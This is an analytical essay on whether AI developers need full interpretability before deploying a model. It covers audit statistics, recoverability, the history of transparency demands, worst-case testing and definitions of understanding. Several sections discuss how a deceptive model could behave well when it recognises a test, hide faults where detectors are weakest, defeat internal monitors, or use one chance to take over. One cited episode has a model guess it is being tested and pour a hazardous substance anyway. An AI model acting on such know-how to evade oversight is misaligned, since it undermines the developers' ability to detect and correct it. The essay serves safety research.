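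The share of the model that researchers must understand to reach a sensitivity of about 99.6% depends on how the fault is distributed. If it sits in one randomly placed component, and the audit recognises it whenever it examines that component, they must understand about 99.6% of the model. If any one of eight randomly scattered components would reveal the fault, half the model is enough, because an audit of half would miss all eight only once in 256 cases. If the fault tends to sit where the tools work badly, the sensitivity could be far lower than the share of the model examined. Premise 4 is therefore strongest for a fault that is confined to a small area or hard for the tools to read.

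### When people can correct some failures

The calculation so far treats every misaligned model that passes as a disaster. If people have a chance r of correcting such a failure after deployment, the irrecoverable risk is the previous result multiplied by (1−r). With r at 90%, people correct 18 of the 20 failures among the 780 models that passed, leaving two, or about 0.26% of those models. The audit now needs a sensitivity of only about 96% to bring the irrecoverable risk down to 0.1%.

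| Chance of correcting a failure (r) | Irrecoverable risk after a clean 90% audit | Sensitivity needed for a risk of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.6% | 99.6% |
| 50% | 1.3% | 99.2% |
| 90% | 0.26% | 96% |
| 99% | 0.026% | 58% |

Increasing recoverability makes the largest difference when it is already high. Raising the chance of correction from zero to 50% barely changes how good an audit developers need, but raising it from 90% to 99% lets them use an audit that misses two in five misaligned models. At 99.5%, they would meet the target without any audit.

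Developers would also find it harder to confirm that an audit had a sensitivity of 99.6% than one of 96%. They might test the audit on models they had deliberately made misaligned. To be 95% confident of a sensitivity of 99.6%, they would need it to catch nearly 800 such models without a miss. For 96%, fewer than 80 would be enough. Either result would apply to naturally misaligned models only if the planted faults were as hard to find as natural ones, and a participant in the dialogue doubted that anybody could arrange this. Faults planted using only simple methods may be too easy to find, while people free to use any method can design faults to defeat the tools, so an audit might miss them even if it would have caught a natural case.

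The same participant thought that even successful interpretability would be unlikely to give him evidence stronger than a factor of ten against deceptive alignment. The 90% audit is close to that limit, since an aligned model is 9.5 times as likely to pass it as a misaligned one. Starting from a 20% chance of misalignment, a factor of ten leaves about 2.4%, and reaching 0.1% would take a factor of about 250. He did not expect a complete explanation to solve this, because it might be a huge program whose parts each made sense but could still interact to produce scheming that nobody had foreseen. If he is right, developers could meet the demand for full understanding and still miss the 0.1% target, unless they also had a better than 95% chance of correcting a failure or good reason to start from a lower probability of misalignment.

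He thought interpretability could much more easily provide strong evidence that a model was deceptive than that it wasn't. Suppose a tool detects only half of misaligned models but raises a false alarm on just 1% of aligned ones. A clean result would lower a 20% estimated chance of misalignment only to about 11%, but an alarm would raise it to about 93%. Such a tool could justify stopping a deployment but never going ahead with one.

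The figures for recoverability depend on r being the same for every failure, which is probably too optimistic. Misaligned models that pass an audit are likely to include those best at hiding, which may also be the hardest to catch or shut down afterwards. A failure can also disable the means of correcting it, as the faulty update did on Viking 1. So r should be the chance of correcting the failures that the audit misses, and a developer's record with milder failures may overstate it. If people could correct 90% of ordinary failures but only half of those the audit misses, the sensitivity they need would rise from about 96% to 99.2%, close to the figure for a failure that nobody can correct.

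## Transparency as a condition of safety before 2020

Researchers were asking for transparent AI systems long before Yudkowsky wrote about the first critical try in 2022. If the demand for full understanding came from the fear of a failure that nobody could correct, the early texts should cite that fear. Some do, at least in part, but others are about mortgages, pacemakers and bridges. The texts also use "transparency" in different senses.

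### Proof, design and inspection

People often treat three different demands as one. The first is for a mathematical proof that a system has a certain property. The second is for designers to build the system so that people can understand it. The third is for tools to inspect a trained network whose developers did not know in advance what it would learn.

*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2014) gives the example of a bank that uses a machine learning algorithm to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination, and the bank replies that this is impossible because the algorithm is not given applicants' race. But the approval rate for black applicants has been falling, and when ten equally qualified people apply as a test, the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

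If the bank had used a decision tree, which is a series of explicit questions, an auditor could read it and might discover that it relied on the addresses of applicants who had once lived in poor areas. With a complicated neural network, the auditor would have to inspect what training had produced, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought it might be nearly impossible to find out why, or even how, the network was judging applicants by race. A proof might not help either. The algorithm does not receive an applicant's recorded race, so the bank could easily prove that it never affects the result, but the discrimination would continue. To prove something more useful, somebody would first have to realise that addresses mattered.

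Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude that algorithms should be "transparent to inspection" because an algorithm that takes over work with social consequences inherits the requirements people place on that work. For example, a person rejected by every bank should be able to find out why. This argument does not depend on having only one try, because the bank's mistake is recoverable. The applicant can sue, and the bank can replace the algorithm.

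### Understanding a design before building it

Yudkowsky had earlier asked for designs that people understand, in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), a book chapter he drafted in 2006. He starts from a result in the theory of computation that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program computes a given function, even one as simple as multiplication. Engineers can still make chips that multiply reliably, because they deliberately choose designs they can understand. Civil engineers likewise need to show only that one particular bridge will carry 30-ton vehicles, not judge every possible structure. Because they can leave a safety margin, they do not have to work out the bridge's exact maximum load.

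This is an argument from ordinary engineering, and it would apply even if people could recover from every failure. It doesn't require complete knowledge, since the engineers need not know the exact load at which the bridge would collapse, though Yudkowsky adds that a rigorous claim about the minimum may require much of the same theory as an exact calculation. He objects to researchers who might combine algorithms that work, without deeply understanding the combined system, and still believe that the result will be friendly. He writes that not knowing how to build a friendly AI is not deadly in itself, as long as researchers know they don't know.

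Later in the chapter, Yudkowsky comes much closer to the idea of one critical try. He argues that programmers can change an AI's code without its consent while they are smarter than it is. A superhuman AI could resist them and would probably win, so its goals must be right by then. He illustrates the danger with a possibly apocryphal story about a neural network meant to detect camouflaged tanks for the US Army. Researchers trained it on 50 photos of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone, and it then classified another 100 photos correctly. In the Pentagon's own tests, it did no better than chance. The researchers' photos showed tanks on cloudy days and trees alone on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. The Pentagon could hand the network back, but people might not be able to withdraw a superintelligence that had learned the wrong goal.

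Yudkowsky also assumes that an AI's intelligence could jump by an arbitrarily large amount. He thinks this assumption is probable and cautious, but he also likes it because it discourages people from proposing to build AI without really understanding it. So he chose the assumption partly because he already wanted people to understand what they built, and did not simply derive the need for understanding from the danger of a sudden jump.

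The demand for proof is clearest in *What I Think, If Not Why*, a blog post that Yudkowsky wrote in 2008. The AI he hoped for would come with a guarantee that its values would survive a billion modifications that it made to itself, one after another. The number explains why testing would not be enough. Suppose each modification has an independent chance ε of changing the AI's values. The chance that the values survive n modifications is

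(1 − ε)ⁿ ≈ e^(−εn).

If each modification has a one-in-a-billion chance of changing an AI's values, the values have only about a 37% chance of surviving a billion modifications. Raising this to 99% would require reducing the chance of a change to about one in 100 billion per modification. No practical number of tests could establish a rate that low, but a proof that every permitted modification preserves the values could. This argument is about small errors accumulating over a very long series of steps, whereas one critical try is about a single step that has to go right. Like one critical try, though, it assumes that nobody could intervene once the values had changed.

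The guarantee would apply to the criterion the AI uses to search for actions, not to the effects of those actions on the world. Bostrom and Yudkowsky explain why with the example of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not predict its moves, because a program that only made moves they had chosen could not have played better than they did. They could still be confident that its moves would tend towards a win. Similarly, the designers of a general AI could not foresee every situation it would meet or every solution it would find, so they would have to verify what it was trying to do. This argument depends on the system acting in unfamiliar situations, not on failure being irreversible. It resembles the premise that a model's behaviour in safer settings does not establish how it will behave later.

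Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein combined several of these concerns in MIRI's 2014 research agenda. They thought the stakes were too high to rely on even extensive testing alone, and that developers also needed a formal understanding of why a system should behave well. But another part of the agenda covered systems that would tolerate their designers' errors and let people correct them. This suggests they thought that developers could not count on getting everything right at the start, and that at least some mistakes could be corrected. By 2026, Yudkowsky was writing that mathematics cannot prove an AI safe.

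### The standards of safety engineers

*Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), by Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, summarises a common view rather than making a demand of its own. According to this view, people can gain some confidence in a system by testing it as a black box, looking only at its inputs and outputs, and they have more ways to check that it is reliable if they can also see how it works. But many of the most powerful AI methods are among the least transparent. In his introductory note, Muehlhauser said he wanted to start a discussion about which parts of the view were wrong or did not apply well to AGI.

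Muehlhauser takes the case for transparency largely from Nusser, who wrote in 2009 about machine learning in safety-related applications. Experts in those fields distrust even very accurate neural networks because it is not feasible to prove that they will perform well on all possible inputs. Nusser also points out that a failure may injure or kill people and that a wrong decision often cannot be corrected. These are ordinary dangers of machinery, whereas one critical try requires a failure that leaves nobody able to fix the fault and prevent further harm. If a faulty pacemaker kills a patient, nobody can undo the death, but the manufacturer can still recall the other pacemakers and correct the fault.

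The engineers Muehlhauser cites sometimes used formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets a precise specification, which can reveal rare faults that testing would probably miss. They had applied it, in full or in part, to flight control systems, pacemakers and the cores of operating systems. But John Fox warned in 1993 that such a proof is only as good as the specifier's ability to anticipate the conditions of use, as in the case of the bank. It also assumes that nothing in those conditions, such as corrupted data or incompatible software, will stop the program from running correctly.

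In 1995, Bowen and Hinchey described a project often cited as a major success for formal methods, although its engineers had applied them to only about a tenth of the system. They advised engineers to be "as formal as possible, but not more formal." The formal methods tradition is therefore a poor source for the demand to understand everything. Even where a fault could kill, engineers usually concentrated their proofs on the critical parts of a system and relied on other methods for the rest. That approach depends on knowing which parts are critical, which is much easier in a system people designed than in a trained network.

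Muehlhauser suggests that people who want safe AI could invest disproportionately in transparent methods and in ways of making opaque ones more transparent. But he asks whether supposedly transparent methods would stay transparent as systems grew. A person may be able to follow a logical system with 200 rules, but it is less clear how transparent one with 100,000 rules would be compared with other kinds of AI of the same size. Bayesian networks, which represent how some facts make others more or less likely, are usually easier to understand than neural networks. But a Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that don't match any human concept may be just as hard to understand.

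### How deep learning changed the demand

Neural networks became the most capable AI systems, which made it harder to demand either proof or understandable designs. Developers who insisted on decision trees or explicit rules would have given up much of what neural networks could do. Those who used neural networks chose the training procedure but could not tell from it what a network would learn.

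*Transparency and AGI safety*, written after OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020, explains why it is hard to prove that a trained system is safe. How the system represents what people want, and any motives it acquires, emerge during training and are not specified in advance, so an argument that starts from the specification cannot fully account for them. Verification also requires people to describe the inputs the system might receive. Even a picture of 28 by 28 pixels, each black or white, has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible versions, or about 10²³⁶. A proof can cover all of these without listing them, but only if somebody can state formally what the system should do with each one. This may be possible for a chip that multiplies, but nobody has formally defined "does not harm people".

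The post also considers adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it to behave better on them. Because developers cannot be sure of finding every such input, the post concludes that they need to understand something about the model's internal reasoning. It acknowledges that this conclusion rests on a failure to imagine other options rather than on a proof.

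Inspection after training already existed in 2013, when Muehlhauser mentioned methods for extracting human-readable rules from neural networks, which he called fairly primitive. By the end of the decade, it had become central to the discussion. In 2018, Christiano considered how inspection might help to rule out a model's worst behaviour, and Olah hoped to use it to audit models before deployment. The 2019 paper on deceptive alignment strengthened the case for inspection, because a model could behave well in order to pass its tests, a problem bridge builders never faced. But the possibility of deception would be a reason to inspect a model even if its developers could try again.

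Inspection also provides a different kind of knowledge from proof. A proof about a design applies to every system that follows the design, and researchers can complete it before they run any of those systems. When they inspect a trained network, they gather evidence about that network, which they can misread and may have to gather again after the next training run. People who demand *full* understanding are partly seeking from inspection the certainty that people had once hoped to get from proof, and it is not obvious that any amount of inspection could provide it.

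*Transparency and AGI safety* gives one reason for transparency that is very close to the idea of one critical try. With exact knowledge of a network, developers would get a "mulligan", a golf term for a second attempt after a bad shot. They might find that an AI intended to run a paperclip factory had been learning about biological weapons, and decide not to use it. But the post says that nobody is anywhere near such exact knowledge. It also says that AGI is fairly likely to go well by default, and it first argues for transparency on the grounds that understanding current systems would help people predict whether the same methods could lead to AGI. One person could therefore want transparency for several reasons, only some of which depended on the possibility of a catastrophe.

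### The October 2019 exchange

In the Alignment Forum's *AI Alignment Open Thread October 2019*, a sceptic complained about a "wave of optimism" over interpretability among safety researchers and invited somebody to defend it. The first person to reply agreed that interpretability is unlikely to satisfy people who expect a discontinuous takeoff, in which AI suddenly becomes far more capable, or people who want a proof that their AGI is safe. But they argued that if takeoff is gradual, regular engineering practices should be appropriate, and tools for seeing inside a model are probably the most obvious thing to try.

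The commenter then stated explicitly that regular engineering usually works well but produces high rather than perfect reliability, so the argument also requires that the first failure not mean automatic loss. This is almost the reverse of the argument for full understanding, which holds that inspection is necessary because there is only one critical try. In the commenter's argument, relying on inspection is sensible only if there is more than one try.

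The reply was most likely by Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, because it matches what he was saying elsewhere. *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* (Bergal, 2019) reports that he put the chance of AI systems being safe without additional intervention at 90%, largely because he expected AI to develop gradually and researchers to correct safety problems as they arose. Shah wrote in his newsletter that if he assumed a discontinuous takeoff, he would put the chance of doom at 70%, though he was far less certain of that number. He also doubted that people could write proofs about the fuzzy concepts in alignment. He thought that MIRI, by contrast, expected trial and error to produce only solutions that appeared to work.

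The comment is good evidence that interpretability research did not simply grow out of belief in one critical try, but weaker evidence about what other researchers thought. The commenter suspected that Olah, Hubinger, Daniel Filan and Matthew Barnett would not justify interpretability as the comment did, and was unsure about Christiano. Some of them may have wanted much more from it than one useful engineering tool among several.

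The sceptic still had doubts, and asked about cases where people notice a problem but deploy the system anyway. Many people think that the AI systems in social media damage public discussion, but companies keep using them because of competition and the lack of technical solutions. The commenter answered that engineering can reveal a problem before it becomes catastrophic, and that people then need enough coordination to stop using the system. The sceptic accepted that interpretability could help people notice misalignment, and said the original complaint was about hopes that it would solve alignment. On this more modest view, partial understanding may be valuable, but only if people act on it.

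The sceptic had asked what would happen if researchers' explanation of a model was wrong 10 or 15% of the time. Another participant defended partial understanding by replying that engineers do not need quantum mechanics to show that a bridge is safe. The simpler physics they use is slightly inaccurate, but a bridge does not look for the cases where it is wrong and exploit them.

The comparison holds only if the errors are unrelated to the danger. Suppose an explanation is wrong about 10% of a model's decisions, and one decision in a thousand is dangerous. If the errors fall at random, about one decision in 10,000 will be both dangerous and wrongly explained. But if the model behaves dangerously only where the explanation is wrong, researchers could miss every dangerous decision, even though the error rate is still 10%. After more thought, the participant accepted that a model might sometimes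 work against its inspectors, and added that Olah and Hubinger seemed to agree that a naive use of transparency tools could fail against deception.

In *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment* (2020), Filan wanted developers to understand mechanistically what a trained system was doing before they deployed it. Yudkowsky had asked for a similar understanding in his 2008 chapter, but from programmers who were designing the AI themselves rather than leaving its design to training.

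## Worst-case and average-case standards for inspecting a model

Developers who inspect a model before deployment might try to show that it rarely behaves badly or that it never does. The case for full understanding depends heavily on which they have to show.

### Rarely and never

Let M(x) be what a model M does when it receives the input x, and let C be a check that gives 1 if the act is unacceptable and 0 if it is acceptable. This notation comes from Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. The average-case standard refers to a distribution D, which specifies how often each input comes up. A model meets the standard if

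Pr[C(M(x)) = 1] ≤ ε, with x drawn from D,

where ε is the highest failure rate the developers will accept. A model meets the worst-case standard if

C(M(x)) = 0 for every possible input x.

A model that fails on one input in a million easily meets an average-case standard of one failure in 10,000, but it does not meet the worst-case standard. It could also stop meeting the average-case standard without changing at all. If users discovered the bad input and passed it around until it was a thousand times more common, the failure rate would rise to one in a thousand. The worst-case standard does not depend on how common an input is, so a change in what users ask cannot affect it. (Many models choose their outputs partly at random, so for them "never" means a negligible probability on every input.)

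In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) writes that safety researchers want to claim that a model will never lie or never manipulate people, whereas machine learning normally deals with expected values over a distribution. He thinks justifying such claims may be slightly easier because perhaps only "deliberate" failures matter, although it is very unclear how to define these formally.

Researchers who want a worst-case standard usually want it only for some mistakes. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* adopts a mixed standard from Christiano, which requires a model to behave acceptably in every case but to earn a high reward only on average. A coding assistant could meet this standard if it occasionally wrote a bug, as long as it never sabotaged a program.

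Developers don't always need to understand a model to guarantee that it will never do a particular thing. Wu and Hilton point out that developers worried about one particular word could easily filter it out. But the behaviour people worry about, such as making and carrying out a long plan, is much harder to specify in a filter.

### What clean tests can establish

If a model fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So n clean tests give 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that an operation is safe because it has not yet gone wrong. It traces the rule to the statistician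 Hanley's 1983 paper "If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?"

After 10,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%, so the model could still fail 300,000 times in a billion uses. Developers would need about three billion clean tests to lower the bound to one failure in a billion.

The true rate may be far lower than the bound, which is an upper limit rather than an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that people who use such bounds in later calculations to be cautious may get worse results than if they had used everything they knew. A developer with good reason to think failures are extremely rare need not plan for 300,000 of them, but that reason has to come from something other than the 10,000 tests.

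Researchers can get more information out of each test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. They measure how likely the model is to give a harmful answer to each query, instead of only recording whether it did. A query that the model almost always refuses may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. The highest of these chances grow predictably as the number of queries increases, so the team fits a line to the top ten and extends it to a larger deployment. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method assumes that the test queries and the real ones come from the same distribution.

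Wu and Hilton tried to estimate the chance of outputs that occur between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion, using only about 65,000 runs of the model. One approach was to search for inputs that produced the output, then correct the estimate for having searched. Another was to fit a statistical distribution to the model's internal numbers and extend it to rare cases. Searching worked better, but Wu and Hilton remained interested in the second approach because it might work where nobody can find a bad input. For example, if a model scrambled its input with a cryptographic hash function, nobody could feasibly find an input that led to a chosen output, but people could easily estimate how often that output would occur by treating the function as random.

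So even incomplete knowledge of a model's internals might help rule out failures that testers cannot produce. This research is at an early stage. Wu and Hilton used models with one to four layers and studied outputs of a single token (a word or word fragment). In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) often got better estimates with a new method based on activations, but they also used small models and single-token outputs.

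### When a model can recognise a test

The rule of three requires independent trials with a constant probability of failure, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary* states. A model that can tell tests from real use may fail at one rate in tests and another in deployment. Ten thousand tests without a failure would then put an upper bound only on the rate in tests, and the rate in deployment could be anything up to 100%.

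Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues prove in *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) that a score averaged over test-like and ordinary contexts cannot reveal how a model's behaviour differs between them. One model might show a certain behaviour in every test and never in ordinary use, while another shows it half the time in both. If half the contexts are tests, both models score 50%. In another example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and its developers claim that it will scheme in no more than 10% of cases after deployment. If recognising a test lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the rate after deployment is 25%. They consider measurements of deception the most exposed to this error, because deception is the behaviour a model has most incentive to suppress when it recognises a test.

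There is evidence that models recognise tests. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work in which Anthropic found internal signs of recognition in about 26% of problems from a coding benchmark and 16% of a test for destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations. The models mentioned their suspicions much less often than these internal signs appeared. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes the related point that a model's failure to mention a test is no evidence that it hasn't noticed one.

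It is less clear how much recognizing a test changes what models do. In *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where it seemed to suspect a test and 39% of those where it didn't. The two groups of episodes may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not prove that suspicion made the model safer, and the paper found no systematic effect on outcomes. In one episode, a model considered that the "correct" response to a simulated test might be to refuse, guessed that the test probably called for pouring a substance anyway, and poured it.

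Developers can respond by making tests more like real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI took past conversations with users and had a new model write the next reply. The model showed signs of taking the conversation for a test about as often in the simulation as in real traffic. The method correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time for misbehaviours whose frequency later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 54% for OpenAI's existing tests on difficult prompts. But it underestimated one misbehaviour by a factor of 21, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the real figure was 35.2. The team attributes the error mainly to differences between the simulation and the real environment.

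This makes clean tests more informative about ordinary conversations. It helps less with the first real opportunity to take over, because earlier models never had such an opportunity and so past conversations can't include one.

### Christiano's three routes

In a 2018 essay, Christiano set out three ways to improve worst-case performance. He argued that good average performance on the training distribution would not be enough, because powerful systems that failed catastrophically might quickly do irreversible damage. He distinguished benign failures, in which a system handles an unfamiliar situation badly, from malign ones, in which it continues to act competently but in pursuit of a goal that nobody intended. He thought it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate all benign failures, and he concentrated on malign ones, which seem close to what Olah later called "deliberate" failures.

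Adversarial training was meant to supply examples of failure. An adversary, which may itself be an AI, searches for them but may miss some. Christiano imagines that finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. A year of searching would then find 24 failures, and a second year only one more, while new ones could keep appearing in the outside world. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried this method on a classifier that filtered descriptions of injuries out of a language model's text, and built a tool to help people find the classifier's mistakes.

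Verification was meant to prove that no input makes the model behave badly, which would cover the failures the adversary missed. But somebody still has to specify what counts as bad behaviour. Christiano suggested that a slow but trusted model of a human overseer might serve as the specification for a faster model. A commenter objected that a worst-case guarantee might take orders of magnitude more queries to the specification than training did. Christiano wasn't sure that this was true in general, particularly if the property was easy for a model to satisfy.

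Transparency was supposed to reveal the conditions under which a model would turn against people. In Christiano's example, aliens train humans to solve math problems. The humans always solve them faithfully, so the aliens might conclude that they always will. If the aliens could read the humans' thoughts, they might discover that the humans worked only because they expected to die otherwise, and would behave very differently if they saw a chance to escape.

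Christiano also argued that researchers might not need to analyse the whole model. A malign failure takes intelligence, and training can only make a part of the model intelligent if that part does something during training. So the machinery behind a malign failure should already be running on the training data, where researchers can observe it, even if it does nothing harmful there. This would make the search much smaller, though Christiano warned that the argument was extremely subtle and easy to get wrong. Researchers would also have to recognise the machinery while it was working harmlessly. He thought this would probably require an overseer much smarter than the model, and hoped that people could build one with the help of other AI systems.

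He expected the three routes to support one another. Transparency could help an adversary find failures, which developers could then train against. But he warned, as Yudkowsky later would, that many rounds of this might leave only the failures that people couldn't understand. He thought developers who were at all unsure of their methods should treat finding even one potential catastrophe as a near miss and seriously rework the project. A commenter thought transparency would add some safety but couldn't guarantee it, since nobody could be sure that the tools showed every way a model might fail.

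### Accidental and concealed faults

*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* separates two reasons for pessimism that people often confuse. The training process is not aimed at producing a model that kills people, so it matters how common bad models are among those it might produce. If half were aligned, there would be a 50% chance of getting an aligned one. A misaligned model, however, may search for harmful actions, so it could be dangerous even if only a tiny fraction of its possible actions would be disastrous.

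The same distinction applies to inspection. An accidental fault does not change in response to being inspected. The network in Yudkowsky's tank story had learned to recognise the weather, and anybody could have discovered this by showing it a tank on a sunny day. For such faults, a detector's past record is a reasonable guide to its future performance, as long as the new faults resemble the old ones. Adding detectors also helps. If two detectors each miss 10% of accidental faults, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% get past both.

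A model that has reason to conceal a fault might hide it wherever the detector is weakest. A detector's average sensitivity is

s = q₁s₁ + q₂s₂ + … ,

where each q is the share of the test cases that hide a fault in a particular way, and each s is the share of those cases that the detector catches. The developers who built the test set chose the q's. A deceptive model may not follow them.

For example, a detector might catch 99% of cases for each of nine ways of hiding misalignment, but only 9% for a tenth way. Its average sensitivity is 90% on a test set with equal numbers of each, but 9% if every misaligned model hides in the tenth way. Under the earlier assumptions about an audit, a clean result would in that case reduce a 20% chance of misalignment only to about 19%, instead of 2.6%. A second detector with the same weakness would hardly help.

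A detector can fail even if the model has no information about it, because discarding every model that the detector flags can select for faults it misses, as training against it can. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes all contemporary machine learning systems as vulnerable to adversarial attack, and researchers have found that people can also defeat monitors of a model's internals.

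A deceptive model might not always find a detector's weakest point. To exploit that weakness, the model would need enough control over its own internals, or selection against detectable faults would have to be strong enough to produce a model that exploits it without such control. The model's chance of escaping detection therefore probably lies somewhere between the average and the worst case, and nobody knows where. A developer worried about concealment should still care more about the cases a detector handles worst than about its average accuracy.

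### Whether the worst case depends on having one try

Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* describes when an average-case standard would be enough. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the AI's decisions. This requires, among other things, that no AI system can seize control before people have time to collect new data and retrain it. If a model starts to behave badly in new circumstances, people can correct it before it does much harm. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler credits Christiano with separating low-stakes alignment from the problem of avoiding catastrophes.

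In the formal version, the AI makes T decisions. The most that any one decision can cost is ρ, and k is the delay, in decisions, before developers can train on what has happened. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned model, to the order of

ρk√T.

If the number of decisions rises a hundredfold, the total loss rises only tenfold, so the average loss per decision falls to a tenth. Christiano proves this only under simplifying assumptions that neural networks do not satisfy, though he gives reasons to expect something similar for them. The bound is useful only if ρk is small compared with everything at stake. With one critical try, a single decision could lose everything, so the bound would not rule out losing everything.

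But ρ can also be very large even when humanity would survive the failure. If a model helps somebody make a biological weapon, thousands of people may die even if the developer withdraws the model the next day. Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts partly on requests for help with dangerous chemical and biological substances, and note that even one failure can be catastrophic when the stakes are this high. A failure rate of one in 100 million would lead to about ten failures in a billion such requests. People making such requests may also search for inputs that make the model fail, so the failure rate in ordinary traffic could be misleadingly low.

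The worst case can therefore matter even when the harm is reversible, and an average can sometimes be useful even when the harm is irreversible. For example, people can rely on the low rate of poisoned water bottles because usually nobody is trying to give them one. The more serious the harm, the lower the failure rate people should accept. An adversary, whether a user or the model itself, makes that rate harder to know. A deceptive model with one chance to take over would create both problems. A developer worried about weapons can at least say which requests are dangerous, and may be able to block many of them without understanding the rest of the model.

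Low stakes alone would not make an AI system safe either. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any large change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. If people could not understand what the AI was doing, their situation could still get steadily worse without any single decision being a catastrophe. Retraining would not help, because people would not know which decisions to correct.

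## What it would mean to understand a network fully

Researchers who want to understand neural networks fully have not agreed on what would count as success. Leo Gao of OpenAI defends the goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay from late 2025, but he admits that nobody has a watertight definition of it. He points out that artificial general intelligence is also hard to define, yet AI capabilities have advanced very fast. A rough direction may be enough for a research programme, but a developer who has promised to understand a model before deploying it needs a definition to know when the work is finished.

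### Readable code, answers, scores and proofs

Olah's definition is the most literal. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* reports that he imagined something like a compiler running backwards. A compiler turns code that people can read into instructions for a machine, and Olah hoped to turn a network into code that people can read. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but it would be faithful to the network. He thought researchers could produce it with enough effort, for example by inspecting every neuron.

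The Linux kernel had more than 25 million lines of code in 2019, which would take over two years to read at one line a second for eight hours a day. Programmers can work on it because its developers divided it into parts with known purposes, so someone changing one part can ignore most of the others. Nobody divided up a neural network this way, but training sometimes produces similar order. Some image networks detect left-facing and right-facing dogs separately and then combine the results, so a researcher who understands one half already understands most of the other. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread discusses such patterns as a way to understand models with an enormous number of features. Most of its examples come from image networks, because superposition has made similar structure much harder to find in language models.

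Olah also expected networks to become easier to read as they improved, because weak ones rely on confused concepts. He thought this would continue until about human level, when networks would begin to use concepts that were crisp but alien to people. The code for such a network might be perfectly faithful to it and still mean little to a human reader.

On another definition, researchers understand a model fully if a person can answer any question about it, given enough time. The person could look up what they needed for each question and would not have to remember the whole explanation.

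A more measurable definition is based on how much of a model's performance an explanation accounts for. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one participant described very ambitious success as, roughly, being able to divide a model into parts, pick one at random, and almost always explain 90% of what training had put into it. The random choice matters because researchers otherwise tend to study the parts that look easiest.

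Full understanding could also mean being able to prove limits on a model's behaviour, but people can sometimes prove such limits without understanding how the model works. For example, a small model with a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens has about 8.6 billion possible three-token inputs, so a computer could run the model on all of them and establish that none produces a certain word. Longer inputs are far too numerous to try one by one, so a proof about them would have to use the model's structure, and in practice somebody would need to understand at least the relevant part of it.

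All of these definitions except proof assume that a network contains an explanation people can find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argued in 2025 that neural networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand, and that it is possible to define how well an explanation fits a model. This is still an assumption, and it may be less true of the most capable networks.

### Replacing activations with predictions

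Gao's essay describes two ideas for measuring progress. The first tests whether researchers' explanations of individual features are correct. Researchers look at the text that activates a feature and write an explanation, such as "active on tokens that follow a single quote". A person or another model then uses only this explanation to predict how active the feature will be at each token of new text. The researchers replace the real activations with these predictions, run the rest of the network, and measure how much the network's performance falls.

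One way to put the result on a scale is to compare three values of the loss, the penalty a language model receives for predicting text badly. Let L be the normal loss, L₀ the loss when researchers freeze the feature at its average value, and Lₛ the loss with the predicted activations. The score is then

(L₀ − Lₛ) / (L₀ − L).

If the normal loss is 2.0, freezing the feature raises it to 3.0, and the predictions bring it down to 2.2, then the explanation scores 0.8. A score of 1 would mean the predictions worked as well as the real activations. To test an explanation of the whole network, researchers would have to replace all the features at once, and small errors in many explanations could add up.

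The explanation has to cover how strongly a feature is active as well as when. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) found a part of one network that had three levels of activation, one each for text outside a list, inside a list, and inside a list within another list. Describing it as "active inside lists" would be true but incomplete, because that wouldn't predict the difference between one level of nesting and two, which the network needs to close the right number of brackets.

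### Causal scrubbing

Researchers could explain every feature accurately and still not know how the features work together. Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests an explanation of a whole circuit, including the claim that the rest of the network does not matter.

Suppose a model has to close a string of text in a Python program with the same kind of quote that opened it. Researchers think one neuron detects that there was an opening quote, and a second is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. They think an attention head, which moves information from one position in the text to another, then copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. They think nothing else in the model is relevant to this task.

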